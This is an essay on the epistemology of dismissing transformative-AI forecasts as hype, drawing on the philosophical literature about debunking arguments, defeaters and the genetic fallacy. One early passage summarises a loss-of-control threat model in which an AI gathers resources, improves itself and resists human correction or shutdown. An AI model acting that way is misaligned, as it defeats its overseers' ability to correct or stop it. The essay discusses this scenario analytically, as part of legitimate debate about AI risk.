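# When is it legitimate to explain away forecasts of transformative AI as hype?

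## What does it mean to explain a forecast away?

Transformative AI is AI that changes society and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some people who forecast its arrival within a few years run companies that sell AI, some study it, and some fear it. Their critics often explain why people believe the forecast instead of addressing the evidence for it. They say that there is money in it, that prophets of revolution are always wrong, or that the idea is a religion in disguise. A debunking explanation is an account of why someone holds a belief, offered as a reason to doubt that belief.

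Suppose the head of an AI company tells a conference that AI will do most research within three years, and a critic answers, "Of course he says that, he is raising money." Both remarks may be true. The critic has explained the forecast by the speaker's motive, without saying anything about research or AI. Most listeners will now trust the forecast less, and they may be right to. It is harder to say how much less, and whether they should lower their trust in the forecast or only in the speaker.

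### What the forecast claims

The executive's sentence is mostly about what AI systems will be able to do and how soon. Forecasts of transformative AI usually also claim that these new capabilities will have large effects on society and that people may lose control of the systems. One of these claims can be true while another is false. AI might become able to do most research, but society might change little for years because laboratories, regulators and clinical trials work no faster than before. AI might also transform the economy and stay under human control throughout.

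Loss of control requires several steps beyond capability, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. A system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources. If it can improve itself, it may pass human ability quickly. People then notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to correct it or shut it down, but they fail because it resists and plans better than they do. Someone can accept that a system might improve itself but reject the claim that it would resist correction. People could also cause a disaster by using AI to make weapons, which would not require a superhuman system. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who easily repurposed a drug-design system to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons.

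Both camps blur these differences. Swoboda and colleagues found that the executive Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on extinction, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. They also found that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of extinction, treated "catastrophic risk" and "extreme risk" as synonyms. This matters for debunking because an explanation that fits one claim may not fit a similar one. An executive obviously gains when investors believe that his product will soon do most research, but it takes a longer explanation to show why he would gain from telling the public that it might kill them.

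### Track record, interest, ancestry

The common dismissals fall into three kinds. A dismissal by track record holds that people who predict revolutions are chronically biased. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for a British campaign against AI, recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years, and that Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars in ten years. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested a similar joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away.

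The critic who called the forecast marketing made a dismissal by interest. Such dismissals became common again in the autumn of 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, described such warnings as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

To dismiss a forecast by ancestry is to trace it to religion or science fiction and treat that origin as discrediting. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists names that critics have given to worries about AI, including "crypto-religious" and "Terminator-like fantasies". The list also includes "paranoid", which names a cause that someone could check, and "nonsense" and "comical", which are not debunking explanations because they name no cause.

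Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence, usually because someone gains from them. A critic who shows that someone gains from a forecast still has to examine the evidence to show that the forecast goes beyond it. People who say "that's just hype" often have support for the charge that someone is making money, but speak as though they had also shown that the claim is exaggerated.

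Critics mix these kinds of dismissal freely, as Jones does when he adds the charge of self-promotion to his list of failed predictions, but each kind needs different evidence. A dismissal by track record needs a fair count of past forecasts, one by interest needs facts about who gains from what, and one by ancestry needs intellectual history. If the executive had already closed his funding round last year, the critic's remark would no longer hold, but the failed predictions about spam and Mars would be just as relevant.

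### The common form

Debunking arguments turn up in disputes about morality, religion, mathematics and colour. What unites them, according to Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, is a step from a premise about what does or does not explain a mental state to a negative verdict on its standing. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the structure in three lines. For a person S and a claim p:

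1. *Causal premise.* Some process X explains S's belief that p.
2. *Epistemic premise.* X does not track the truth about p.
3. *Conclusion.* S's belief that p is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth, roughly, when it tends to produce a belief if the belief is true and not otherwise. A coin toss doesn't track the truth, and neither does the devotion of Kahane's doting mother, who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. In the conference case, the argument is that the executive holds his belief because he needs money, and that he would need it whether or not AI was about to do most research. In the track-record version, the cause is a habit of expecting revolutions, which produces forecasts in quiet decades too. In the ancestry version, it is an inherited story about the end of the world, which people would go on telling even if AI had stopped improving.

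The argument needs both premises, but critics commonly state only the causal one. That is not enough, because well-founded beliefs have causes too. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because one remembers that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Likewise, if the executive believes his forecast because he sees the results inside his own laboratory every day, that causal explanation makes the forecast more credible.

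### Four targets

Kahane's conclusion is about the believer's justification. Someone who says "Of course he says that" could be challenging that justification or any of three other things, and the damage depends on which.

One way to explain a forecast away is to discount the speaker's word. If the executive offers only the forecast, his word is evidence only to the extent that he would have been less likely to make the forecast if it were false. His need for money weakens that evidence by making him more likely to make the forecast even if it is false. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, treats this as the ordinary case of debunking, in which we hear a report, attribute a bias to the person who made it, and give the report less weight. One of his examples is the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who kept his political views despite the disagreement of his colleague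 Robert Nozick, partly because, as Ballantyne tells it, he thought Nozick was biased.

Whether a speaker is justified in his belief is a separate question from whether his audience should discount it. The executive may have seen unpublished results that fully justify his forecast, but an audience that cannot see them would still be wise to discount what he says. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), grants that the Anthropic researchers who warn of extinction speak in good faith. That means they are not lying, but they may still lack good reasons, because people can honestly come to believe something they want to be true.

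Now suppose the executive puts up a chart showing that the length of the tasks AI can finish has doubled at a steady rate for years, and he extends the line for three more. The audience can now assess his argument instead of taking the conclusion on trust. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* notes that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but that whether an argument is valid does not depend on whether a liar made it. The executive's motive is a good reason to check whether he picked the steepest chart available, but it does not show that he did. If the figures come from the company's private tests, though, the audience is again relying on his word and has the same reason to discount it.

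Seymour attacks the argument as well as explaining why people make it. He holds that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so talk of its "goals" describes regularities in its output, not causes that could generate further goals. That objection may be right or wrong, but its merit doesn't depend on whether anyone at Anthropic owns shares in the company.

The remaining target is the truth of the forecast. Whether AI will do most research within three years doesn't depend on the executive's finances. Kahane insists that debunking arguments are "purely negative", meaning that they can show that someone is not justified in believing p, but on their own do nothing to show that p is false. He adds that both sides of a dispute may have debunking explanations to answer. Yampolskiy offers one for the sceptics, whose careers and stock options he thinks give them reason to play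 down the danger.

One popular complaint addresses none of the four. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as the Distraction Argument, in which talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now by raising investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions and turning lawmakers towards the future. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both. Even if every premise held, the conclusion would be about what people ought to discuss and not whether the forecasts are true, since a true forecast can distract too.

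### Evidence and defeaters

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of evidence, which helps explain why the critic's remark bears on some of these targets and not on others. First-order evidence bears directly on whether a claim is true, while higher-order evidence bears on how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* retells the standard illustration, in which a pilot works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed, and she knows that pilots at this altitude get such sums right only half the time. The gauges are first-order evidence about the fuel. The altitude is higher-order evidence because it gives her reason to doubt her arithmetic without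 bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Most philosophers who discuss the case think she should become less confident, though some deny it. In the running example, the chart is first-order evidence, and the executive's need for money is higher-order evidence about how well the executive has read it.

A defeater takes away or weakens the justification for a belief. John Pollock, who developed the theory, distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a woman believes there is a sheep in a field, and the field's owner tells her there are none. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop treating something as support for the claim, but not a reason to think the claim false. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent explains that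 red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor is left with only the grounds she had before she looked.

Someone who thought it very unlikely that AI would do most research within three years, and who then hears the executive and discounts him completely, will still think it very unlikely. The critic's dismissal can then look like a refutation, even though the listener had all of that doubt beforehand. The listener's reasons for the doubt need as much scrutiny as the executive's reasons for his forecast. A rebutting defeater would have to be evidence against the forecast itself, such as proof that the chips it requires cannot be made in time.

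Higher-order evidence resembles an undercutting defeater, but it gives a person reason to doubt her own reasoning. After learning about the lamps, the visitor can still say that she judged sensibly from what she had seen, while the pilot cannot be sure that she did. If the questions in an AI test leaked into a model's training data, a high score no longer supports the claim that the model is capable, however carefully everyone reasoned from it. For an executive who has hoped for ten years to see that score, the problem is instead whether he can trust his own reading of any score.

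The pilot's reason for doubt also applies only to her. According to the philosopher David Christensen, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody on the ground who looks at the same dials has no reason to doubt the calculation. An outsider who can read the executive's chart for himself is in the same position, though his own biases may still give him reason to doubt his reading.

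### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim false because of where it came from. Maarten Boudry's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) recounts that Nazi Germany introduced the first public smoking ban and that the tobacco industry later made use of this fact. The ban's origin is no reason to reject it, because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. It is also a mistake to judge a claim true because of where it came from. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents demand it, and then a version in which the position makes her lose donations instead. Neither her calculation in the first case nor her courage in the second determines whether the position is correct. Similarly, a researcher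 who resigns from an AI company to warn the public has shown that he is sincere, but not that he is right.

Still, origins are sometimes good evidence. Klement points out that a belief produced by a reliable process is probably true. An unreliable process is much weaker evidence that a belief is false, because such processes are usually just haphazard, and a toy that answers yes or no at random gets half its answers right. To infer that a belief is false, we need to know that it came from an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces falsehoods much more often than truths. One of Klement's examples is an astrologer's very detailed prediction about somebody's life. Dismissal by track record can therefore be stronger than the other kinds. If bold, dated forecasts of technological revolution have nearly always failed, that is some reason to expect the next one to fail. A need for money or a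 religious pedigree shows at most that the forecaster would have made the same forecast whether or not it was true.

Boudry goes further than Klement and thinks the very idea of a genetic fallacy is misleading. He holds that a belief's history is irrelevant only to someone who has an independent justification for it. Someone who has the proof that there is no largest prime number can ignore having learned this while drunk, or from a Nazi. People who believe that a Ouija board spells out messages from the dead have no such proof, and once they learn that the participants push the cup with tiny unconscious hand movements, they have hardly any reason left for the belief. Boudry concludes that there is no principled line between the reasons for a belief and its causes. This is an overstatement, because his own contrast between the prime number and the Ouija board depends on such a line. But he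 is right that how much a belief's origin matters depends on what other support the belief has.

AI forecasts fall between those two cases, and some parts of a forecast are closer to one case than other parts are. Anyone with access to the figures on the executive's chart can check them, and his finances don't affect the result of that check. Extending the line for three more years takes judgement, which his need for money could have influenced.

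## What do evolutionary debunking arguments require, and do AI forecasts fit them?

The executive's need for money debunks the forecast only if forecasts that arise from such a need fail to track the truth. Philosophers have debated what it means to track the truth mostly in disputes over morality. Some hold that evolution gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, not because they are true, and that the beliefs lose their justification once we learn this. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce published the best-known versions of this argument in 2006.

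### Survival and moral truth

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from judgements that people make in very different cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that a kindness deserves one in return, and that we have reason to avoid what threatens our lives. Creatures who judged the opposite would have run off cliffs and attacked their young, and would have left few descendants. On her account, natural selection shaped simple feelings that something is called for, which other animals seem to share, rather than finished moral judgements. These feelings then influenced what people judged on reflection. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might have felt called on to kill other men's children, and the moral judgements we reached on reflection would have been very different too.

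Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right whatever anyone's attitudes to them. If a realist says that natural selection had no connection with these truths, Street replies that selection could have led us to them only by luck, as a boat left to the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. She adds that we can assess a value judgement only by relying on other value judgements. If selection has distorted those too, we can't rely on reflection to correct the errors.

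The realist may say instead that our ancestors did better because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Noticing a fire or a predator helps an animal avoid injury, but moral truths pose no physical danger, so it is unclear how recognising them would help. Her simpler explanation is that people who thought they should care for their children left more descendants simply because they cared for them. The same kind of explanation covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse. The realist can hardly explain that tendency by saying our ancestors saw that outsiders deserve it.

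Joyce's version, in his book *The Evolution of Morality*, rests on the general principle that if a well-supported theory completely explains why we hold a belief without presupposing that the belief is true, then learning the theory must affect the belief's justification (quoted in Egeland 2022, *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*). Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for accepting or rejecting our moral beliefs, though he thinks we may keep morality as a useful fiction. Street, as Kahane reads her, finds such scepticism so implausible that she gives up realism instead.

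### What the premises demand

When Kahane applies his schema to everything we value, he adds a line:

1. *Causal premise.* Evolution accounts for our evaluative beliefs, that is, our beliefs about what is good or right.
2. *Epistemic premise.* Evolution does not track evaluative truth.
3. *Metaethical assumption.* Evaluative truths are objective, meaning that they do not depend on our attitudes.
4. *Conclusion.* None of our evaluative beliefs is justified.

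The argument needs the third line because a process can miss the truth only if there is a truth independent of our attitudes. AI forecasts easily meet this condition, because there will be a fact about how much research AI does in three years, whatever anyone feels about it now.

The causal premise requires more than showing that a belief has an irrelevant cause, because, as Kahane points out, every belief has irrelevant causes somewhere in its history. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but that is no objection to relativity. An irrelevant cause debunks a belief only if it leaves no room for causes that track the truth. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx got his views on alienation from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if the disease set Marx thinking, it may only have drawn his attention to something he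 had other reasons to believe, or he may have found good reasons later that kept him convinced. But if the disease also determined which reasons he found convincing, he was rationalising. Kahane thinks that when an irrelevant cause explains only part of a belief, the belief's justification should fall in proportion.

The executive's need for money could have influenced his forecast in any of these ways. If it only led him to commission his chart, and the chart convinced him, it doesn't weaken his justification. If it made him pick the steepest of five charts, it weakens his justification somewhat. If he would have made the forecast without any chart, it removes his justification altogether.

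### What could "tracking the truth" mean?

Kahane relies on an intuitive understanding of the epistemic premise. Egeland objects that without an analysis, nobody can be sure what failing to track the truth means. Philosophers have offered several analyses, which we can compare using two imaginary forecasters. An analyst checks the figures on the executive's chart, extends the line, and concludes that AI will do most research within three years. A fundraiser at the company believes the same thing because it wins over investors and he has repeated it until it seems obvious to him.

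Perhaps a belief fails to track the truth when it is *insensitive*, meaning that the person would still have held it if it had been false. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, add that we must hold fixed the method by which the person formed the belief. They use Robert Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees her grandson and judges that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe it. But she would then be relying on what they told her. If we hold fixed her method of looking at him, her belief is sensitive.

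The fundraiser's belief is insensitive, because he would hold it even if AI were about to stall, as long as his line still won over investors. But the analyst's belief is insensitive too, which is a problem for this reading. If AI were going to stall next year for a reason nobody had foreseen, today's chart would look the same and she would make the same forecast. *Debunking and fully apt belief* (Thurow, 2018) describes a drunk and unskilled player who throws a dart backwards over his shoulder and reasonably expects to miss. He would expect to miss even if he were about to hit the bullseye. If insensitivity were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit every belief that goes beyond the evidence by induction, including all forecasts.

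Another proposal is that the belief must be *unsafe*, which means that the person could easily have been wrong using the same method. Suppose you learn that your belief came from a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its opposite. The same pill could easily have made you believe the opposite, so you should stop trusting the belief. The analyst's forecast is unsafe if a slightly different choice of test or starting year would have moved her date from three years away to fifteen. If every reasonable choice gives about the same date, and nothing is likely to break the trend, her forecast is fairly safe.

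In judging whether a belief is safe, Clarke-Doane and Baras count errors on similar questions as well as on the question itself. Someone who works out tips with a faulty rule may happen to get 20 per cent of $9.98 right every time, but the belief is still unsafe because the rule gives wrong answers on other bills. The fundraiser's belief that AI will do most research in three years is unsafe for the same reason, since his method would have led him to promise a cure for ageing if investors had wanted that. It is unsafe even if he could not easily have been wrong about AI, because his script never changes and AI is so firmly on course that it could not easily fail to do what he predicts.

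A further reading, close to Joyce's principle, requires an *explanatory link* between the belief and the fact. Forecasts pose a problem for this reading, because the future does not explain what anyone believes now. Egeland reports an objection by the philosopher Shaun Nichols that someone is justified in believing he will go to work at eight tomorrow, even though this belief comes entirely from his present intentions and expectations. Nichols also mentions the chemist Lavoisier, who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. This belief was false, so no correct explanation of it can presuppose its truth, but Lavoisier may have had good evidence for it.

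The reading can still work if we allow the belief and the fact to share a cause. My intention to go to work explains both why I expect to be there and, if all goes well, why I am there. Likewise, the growth in what AI can do explains the analyst's forecast, and if she is right, it will also explain why AI does most research three years from now. What investors like to hear explains the fundraiser's belief but would not explain why it came true. His forecast might help make itself true by raising money for the research, but a false forecast can raise money too.

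Joshua Schechter argues in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief* that learning a belief's origin debunks it by ruling out any satisfying explanation of how the belief came to be correct. This account fits the contrast between the analyst and the fundraiser. If the analyst turns out to be right, we can explain how she managed it, whereas if the fundraiser does, we can only say that he was lucky or that somebody better informed wrote his script.

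### Clarke-Doane's objection

Justin Clarke-Doane denies that the evolutionary argument undermines moral beliefs. He and Dan Baras defend a principle they call Modal Security, which holds that unless evidence suggests a belief is false, it can undermine the belief only by giving some reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. They argue that the evolutionary story gives no such reason. The most basic moral truths hold necessarily if they hold at all, so they could not easily have been different. Debunkers themselves often say that evolution was bound to give us some of our moral beliefs, so we could not easily have believed the opposite. Those beliefs are therefore safe if they are true.

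A belief is sensitive if we would not hold it were it false. Belief in a necessary moral truth meets this condition automatically, because the truth could not have been false. Other moral truths, such as that Hitler was wicked, are not necessary, but our belief in them can still be sensitive. If Hitler had not been wicked, he would have behaved differently, and we would have judged him differently.

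Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, reply that our grounds for thinking our moral beliefs safe are themselves moral beliefs. For example, I think my belief that promises create obligations is safe partly because I think promises could not easily have failed to create them. If the evolutionary story undermines that reason, it also undermines my confidence that the belief is safe. A debunker can therefore accept a modest version of Modal Security and still make the argument, though this doesn't prove that the story undermines either the reason or the confidence. A stronger version would block the argument by requiring the debunker to give positive reason to think that our moral beliefs are unsafe or insensitive, but Korman and Locke say this version gives the wrong result in other cases.

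Clarke-Doane's objection does not protect the forecast that AI will do most research within three years, because that forecast is not a necessary truth. He and Baras accept that when a claim could have been either true or false, learning that some bias was bound to make us believe it gives us reason to doubt that our belief is sensitive to its truth. Their example is our tendency to overrate ourselves. A critic who can show that the fundraiser would have made the same forecast whatever the outcome has therefore met a condition that moral debunkers have trouble meeting. But the analyst's forecast is also insensitive to the outcome, so the critic needs a test that distinguishes the two forecasters.

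### Had the curves been flat

The dart player shows how to repair the sensitivity test. His belief that he will miss cannot depend on where the dart will land, but it does depend on his evidence, because he would have been less sure of missing if he had been sober, skilled and facing the board. We can likewise ask whether an AI forecaster would have said the same thing if the evidence had been different. If the tasks that AI can finish had not become any longer for years, the analyst would have extrapolated that trend and made a different forecast, while the fundraiser would have made the same one.

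The answer can be a matter of degree. A forecaster who says three years when the curves are steep, and would have said six if they had been flat, is partly following the data. Following Kahane, we should lower our trust in that forecast in proportion rather than reject it. An analyst can also read every chart correctly and still fail the test. Suppose that whenever one curve went flat, she switched to another that was still rising, from the length of tasks to exam scores and then to spending on chips. Each forecast would depend on the curve in front of her, but her conclusion would never change. The test therefore has to cover how she chooses her curves as well as how she reads them.

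The fundraiser might pass the test indirectly. If his script came from a colleague who studied the figures and would have rewritten it had they been flat, what he says still depends on the figures, even though he has never seen them. A critic could check this by comparing old scripts with the results available when the company wrote them. They could see whether the promised date moved when a model did worse than expected, and whether the company made the same promise before anybody had measured anything. If the wording stayed the same whether results were good or bad, that is much better evidence against the forecast's credentials than the company's desire for money.

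A forecast can pass the test and still be inaccurate. The analyst may respond to every new figure but wrongly assume that the trend will continue, and that assumption has to be judged on first-order evidence. The test also applies to anyone who rejects the forecast. A sceptic who would have called it hype however steep the curves were is no more responsive to the evidence than the fundraiser.

### When true beliefs pay

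The argument that evolution favours useful beliefs might seem to threaten science and common sense as well as morality. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, John Wilkins and Paul Griffiths try to protect science and common sense by looking for what they call a Milvian bridge, named after the battle of 312 that the emperor Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true. A Milvian bridge connects the facts to the evolutionary success of a class of beliefs in a way that makes it reasonable to accept those beliefs. In practice, this means that the beliefs were useful because they were true.

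Beliefs about everyday objects have such a bridge, because an animal's actions usually succeed if its beliefs about its surroundings are true and waste effort if they are false. Wilkins and Griffiths think it is a mistake to say that selection favours fitness instead of truth, because tracking the truth is one way of being fit. They compare this to the case of frogs that signal by waving a leg. Biologists can ask whether selection favoured the signal for being silent or for working in noisy streams, but not whether it favoured working in noisy streams or fitness, because working in noisy streams is how the signal would increase fitness. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen, and it is hard to see why selection would favour such a demanding organ if it didn't produce true beliefs.

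Evolved beliefs can still be false, because accuracy takes time and energy, and some errors do more harm than others. A bird may often flee from harmless birds overhead because missing one hawk would be worse. Someone who warns that people may lose control of AI might reason in the same way, accepting many false alarms to avoid one disaster. The false alarms would not show that this person ignores the evidence, but they would be a reason to give any single alarm less weight.

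Calculus did not help our ancestors survive, so evolution gives us no direct reason to trust science. Wilkins and Griffiths argue that it gives us an indirect one. Evolution gives us reason to trust ordinary reasoning, which is good enough to check the data and arguments behind scientific conclusions and to find its own faults. They find neither kind of reason to trust religious beliefs, or moral beliefs if those are about objective facts.

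The same idea distinguishes the two forecasters. The analyst's success depends on the truth if her clients plan around her forecasts, because she loses their business when she is wrong. The fundraiser succeeds when the investors sign, years before anyone can know whether he was right, so his success depends on the truth only to the extent that investors check the figures first or remember his earlier promises. But his claim still has an indirect bridge if somebody can support it with measurements and sound reasoning, even if he never does.

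### Believers who have arguments

The debate over religion has dealt most fully with believers who have arguments as well as a motive. Wilkins and Griffiths discuss one theory that people are quick to see an agent behind events because missing one was dangerous, and that belief in hidden gods is a side effect. Another theory is that making sacrifices for a religion shows loyalty to the group. On this theory, Constantine's army won because a shared faith held it together, whether or not the faith was true. Wilkins and Griffiths conclude that people would have religious beliefs even if all those beliefs were false, but add that "debunking is not disproving" and that independent reasons for belief would keep their force.

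Launonen and Visala, in *Milvian Bridges in Science, Religion, and Theology*, report a reply to debunking arguments that Visala made with Jonathan Jong. The chemist August Kekulé thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was not evidence for or against the structure, which experiments later confirmed. Jong and Visala think religious believers can likewise escape debunking if they have good evidence, however they came to believe. Thurow agrees that the debunking argument is plausible against people whose belief comes only from the processes psychologists describe, but he thinks most believers also rely on arguments.

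Taylor Davis, another philosopher Launonen and Visala discuss, replies that few ordinary believers know any good arguments for their beliefs. They learn their religion from the people around them. He thinks religions spread because they help groups cooperate, while scientific theories spread because they predict accurately. This would explain why schoolchildren in India and the United States learn the same astronomy, while belief in karma is common in India and Christianity is common in the United States. Launonen and Visala object that Davis compares expert science with popular religion. Most people take science on trust too, and their beliefs can be justified if the experts they trust have justified beliefs. This defence depends on the experts' reliability, and Launonen and Visala themselves rank theology well below the natural sciences for agreement and rigour.

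An argument protects a belief from debunking only if it helps to keep the belief in place. If the fundraiser learns to present the chart but would repeat his claim after someone showed that the chart was wrong, the chart is only a rationalisation. Davis's point about agreement suggests another check. If people who would profit from the forecast's failure and people who would profit from its success reach the same conclusion from the same data, neither group's interests explain their agreement well.

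### The burden of proof

Street's argument is strong largely because we have no independent way to check moral beliefs, but we can check AI forecasts. Without relying on the company's hopes, a critic who distrusts it can measure how long a task an AI system can finish, using a set of tasks, records of how long people take to do them, and a way to grade the results. In three years, anyone can also see whether AI does most research, and smaller predictions can be checked sooner.

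Forecasters' claims about what AI can do can be checked by measurement, but those measurements are weaker evidence about how fast society will change, and weaker still about whether people will lose control of AI. If people do lose control, the question will be settled too late for anyone to act on the answer. Kahane argues that the origins of a belief matter most where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. Debunking therefore has more force against confident claims about loss of control than against claims about measured abilities, and it applies equally whether those confident claims are that people will lose control or that they will keep it.

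The critic of an AI forecast has more to prove than the moral debunker because there is usually some data. Kahane says it does not matter whether any particular evolutionary story about our values is correct, as long as some such story is likely, because he doubts that any plausible one would involve tracking moral truth. The critic cannot similarly argue that some motive or other must lie behind a forecast, because the forecaster may have based it on the measurements, even if they also have a great deal to gain. The critic has to make it more plausible that the forecast would have stayed the same without the measurements, and has to do this separately for the fundraiser and the analyst.

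The forecaster also has a burden of proof, which comes before the critic's. Jong and Visala remark that when someone has no evidence for a belief, a debunking argument seems no better than asking for their reasons and pointing out that they gave none. The critic of the fundraiser can ask to see the figures behind his forecast. If there are none, the critic has shown that the forecast is supported only by the fundraiser's word, without needing a theory of his motives.

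## When is a biased origin a reason to doubt a belief?

A forecaster can ask herself the critic's question of whether she would believe her forecast without the measurements. The question is hard to answer because biased people usually find their own arguments convincing. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly through the story of a student who chose between two universities.

### Oxford or Harvard

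In 1961 the future political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true by their meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on how the world is ("all bachelors are untidy"). He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. According to *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016), Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

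Oxford was an irrelevant influence on Cohen's belief, but such influences can be harmless. Roger White, the philosopher who gave the example of baby Owen, points out that if he had never studied philosophy, he would not believe that David Hume was born in 1711. His choice of subject has nothing to do with when Hume was born, but that gives him no reason to doubt the date.

Suppose an AI researcher took a job in San Francisco instead of Boston because she preferred the weather. Nearly all her friends and colleagues there expect transformative AI within five years, and after a year she expects it too. If she had gone to Boston, she would probably have read the same papers and expected it to arrive much later. She needs to know whether her belief is more like Cohen's or more like White's belief about Hume.

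### Is the worry really about disagreement?

White distinguishes two ways an explanation could debunk a belief. A *blocking* debunker stops the belief from being justified, whether or not the believer knows about it. For example, if a man believes he will win the lottery only because he wants to win, his belief is not justified. An *undermining* debunker removes a justification the believer had until he learned of the debunker, as the news about the red lamps did to the visitor in the widget factory. If Cohen had good arguments for his belief, studying at Oxford did not block his justification, but learning about Oxford's influence may still undermine it.

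White doubts that it should. He suggests that such a discovery merely gives Cohen a reason to go back over the arguments, and that he can keep his belief if they still look good. Any loss of confidence would come from faults he found in the arguments, not from the discovery itself.

White compares two cases to argue that a belief's origin gives no additional reason to doubt it. In No Correlation, people disagree about some question, but their opinions follow no pattern. In Correlation, just as many people disagree, but their opinions correlate with something about their backgrounds, such as where they studied. White thinks that Correlation gives nobody a stronger reason to lower their confidence than No Correlation does. If he is right, Cohen's real problem is that able people who know the same arguments disagree with him, and it would be just as serious if the dissenters were spread evenly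 over both universities. Our researcher already knows that many economists expect slower change, so on White's view, a critic who tells her "you only believe that because you live in San Francisco" gives her no further reason for doubt.

White also considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White grants that this still casts doubt on Cohen's belief, but he thinks the natural explanations, such as that clever professors can argue persuasively for a false view, again involve disagreement.

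Vavova replies that disagreement and irrelevant influences are both evidence of error, but often of different errors. When two people add up a bill and get different totals, one of them has probably made a slip, whereas a more systematic error is likely if people's opinions follow their upbringing. An influence can also be worrying when nobody disagrees, for example if a dictator has brainwashed the whole population or if, as Street argues, evolution shaped everyone's values without regard to their truth.

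Worsnip answers White's two cases more directly in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*. A random split suggests at most that one side has reasoned badly, but a split that follows people's backgrounds or interests makes it more likely that both sides have. White had dismissed as unrealistic the idea that professors bully their students or that students treat them as gurus. Worsnip's more ordinary explanation is that students want to fit in and not seem obtuse, so they unknowingly look for arguments that support the local view.

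This answers White, but not every correlation is a sign of bias. Perhaps people in San Francisco have seen results that people in Boston have not. Or perhaps people who already expected transformative AI moved to San Francisco to work on it, in which case the city did not cause their belief. The researcher knows that she moved for the weather and read papers that were available everywhere, so neither explanation applies to her.

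### Counting oneself lucky

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone in Cohen's position could "count it as a piece of luck" that his upbringing had led him to the view that the evidence supports. If Cohen has good reasons for his belief, he still has them after learning how he came to appreciate them.

Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence about their own minds. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt the belief, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine. Dworkin accepted such consequences, but most people would not.

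In her main example, Primed, you take part in an experiment. You watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients, a subject you know nothing about. The data convince you that they do, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to tell you that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that made them read the data in a particular way. Those participants all reached the conclusion the cues led them to, and they found the data compelling. The experimenters cannot tell you which group you were in.

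You can't establish that you were in the unprimed half by saying that the data show pet therapy works, because the primed participants can say the same thing with equal conviction. An experimenter who has read the same data can reasonably conclude that she was lucky not to be primed, because she has no evidence that anyone primed her. It is merely possible that someone did, just as she might be a brain in a vat, whereas you have learned that your own chance of having been primed is about one in two.

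Vavova derives the Good Independent Reason Principle from this: to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must revise your confidence accordingly, insofar as you can. "Mistaken" here covers being irrational or unreliable as well as believing something false. "Independent" means that in judging how likely you are to be mistaken, you may not rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence that led you to it. Without that restriction, any biased person could dismiss the suspicion of bias by repeating the biased reasoning.

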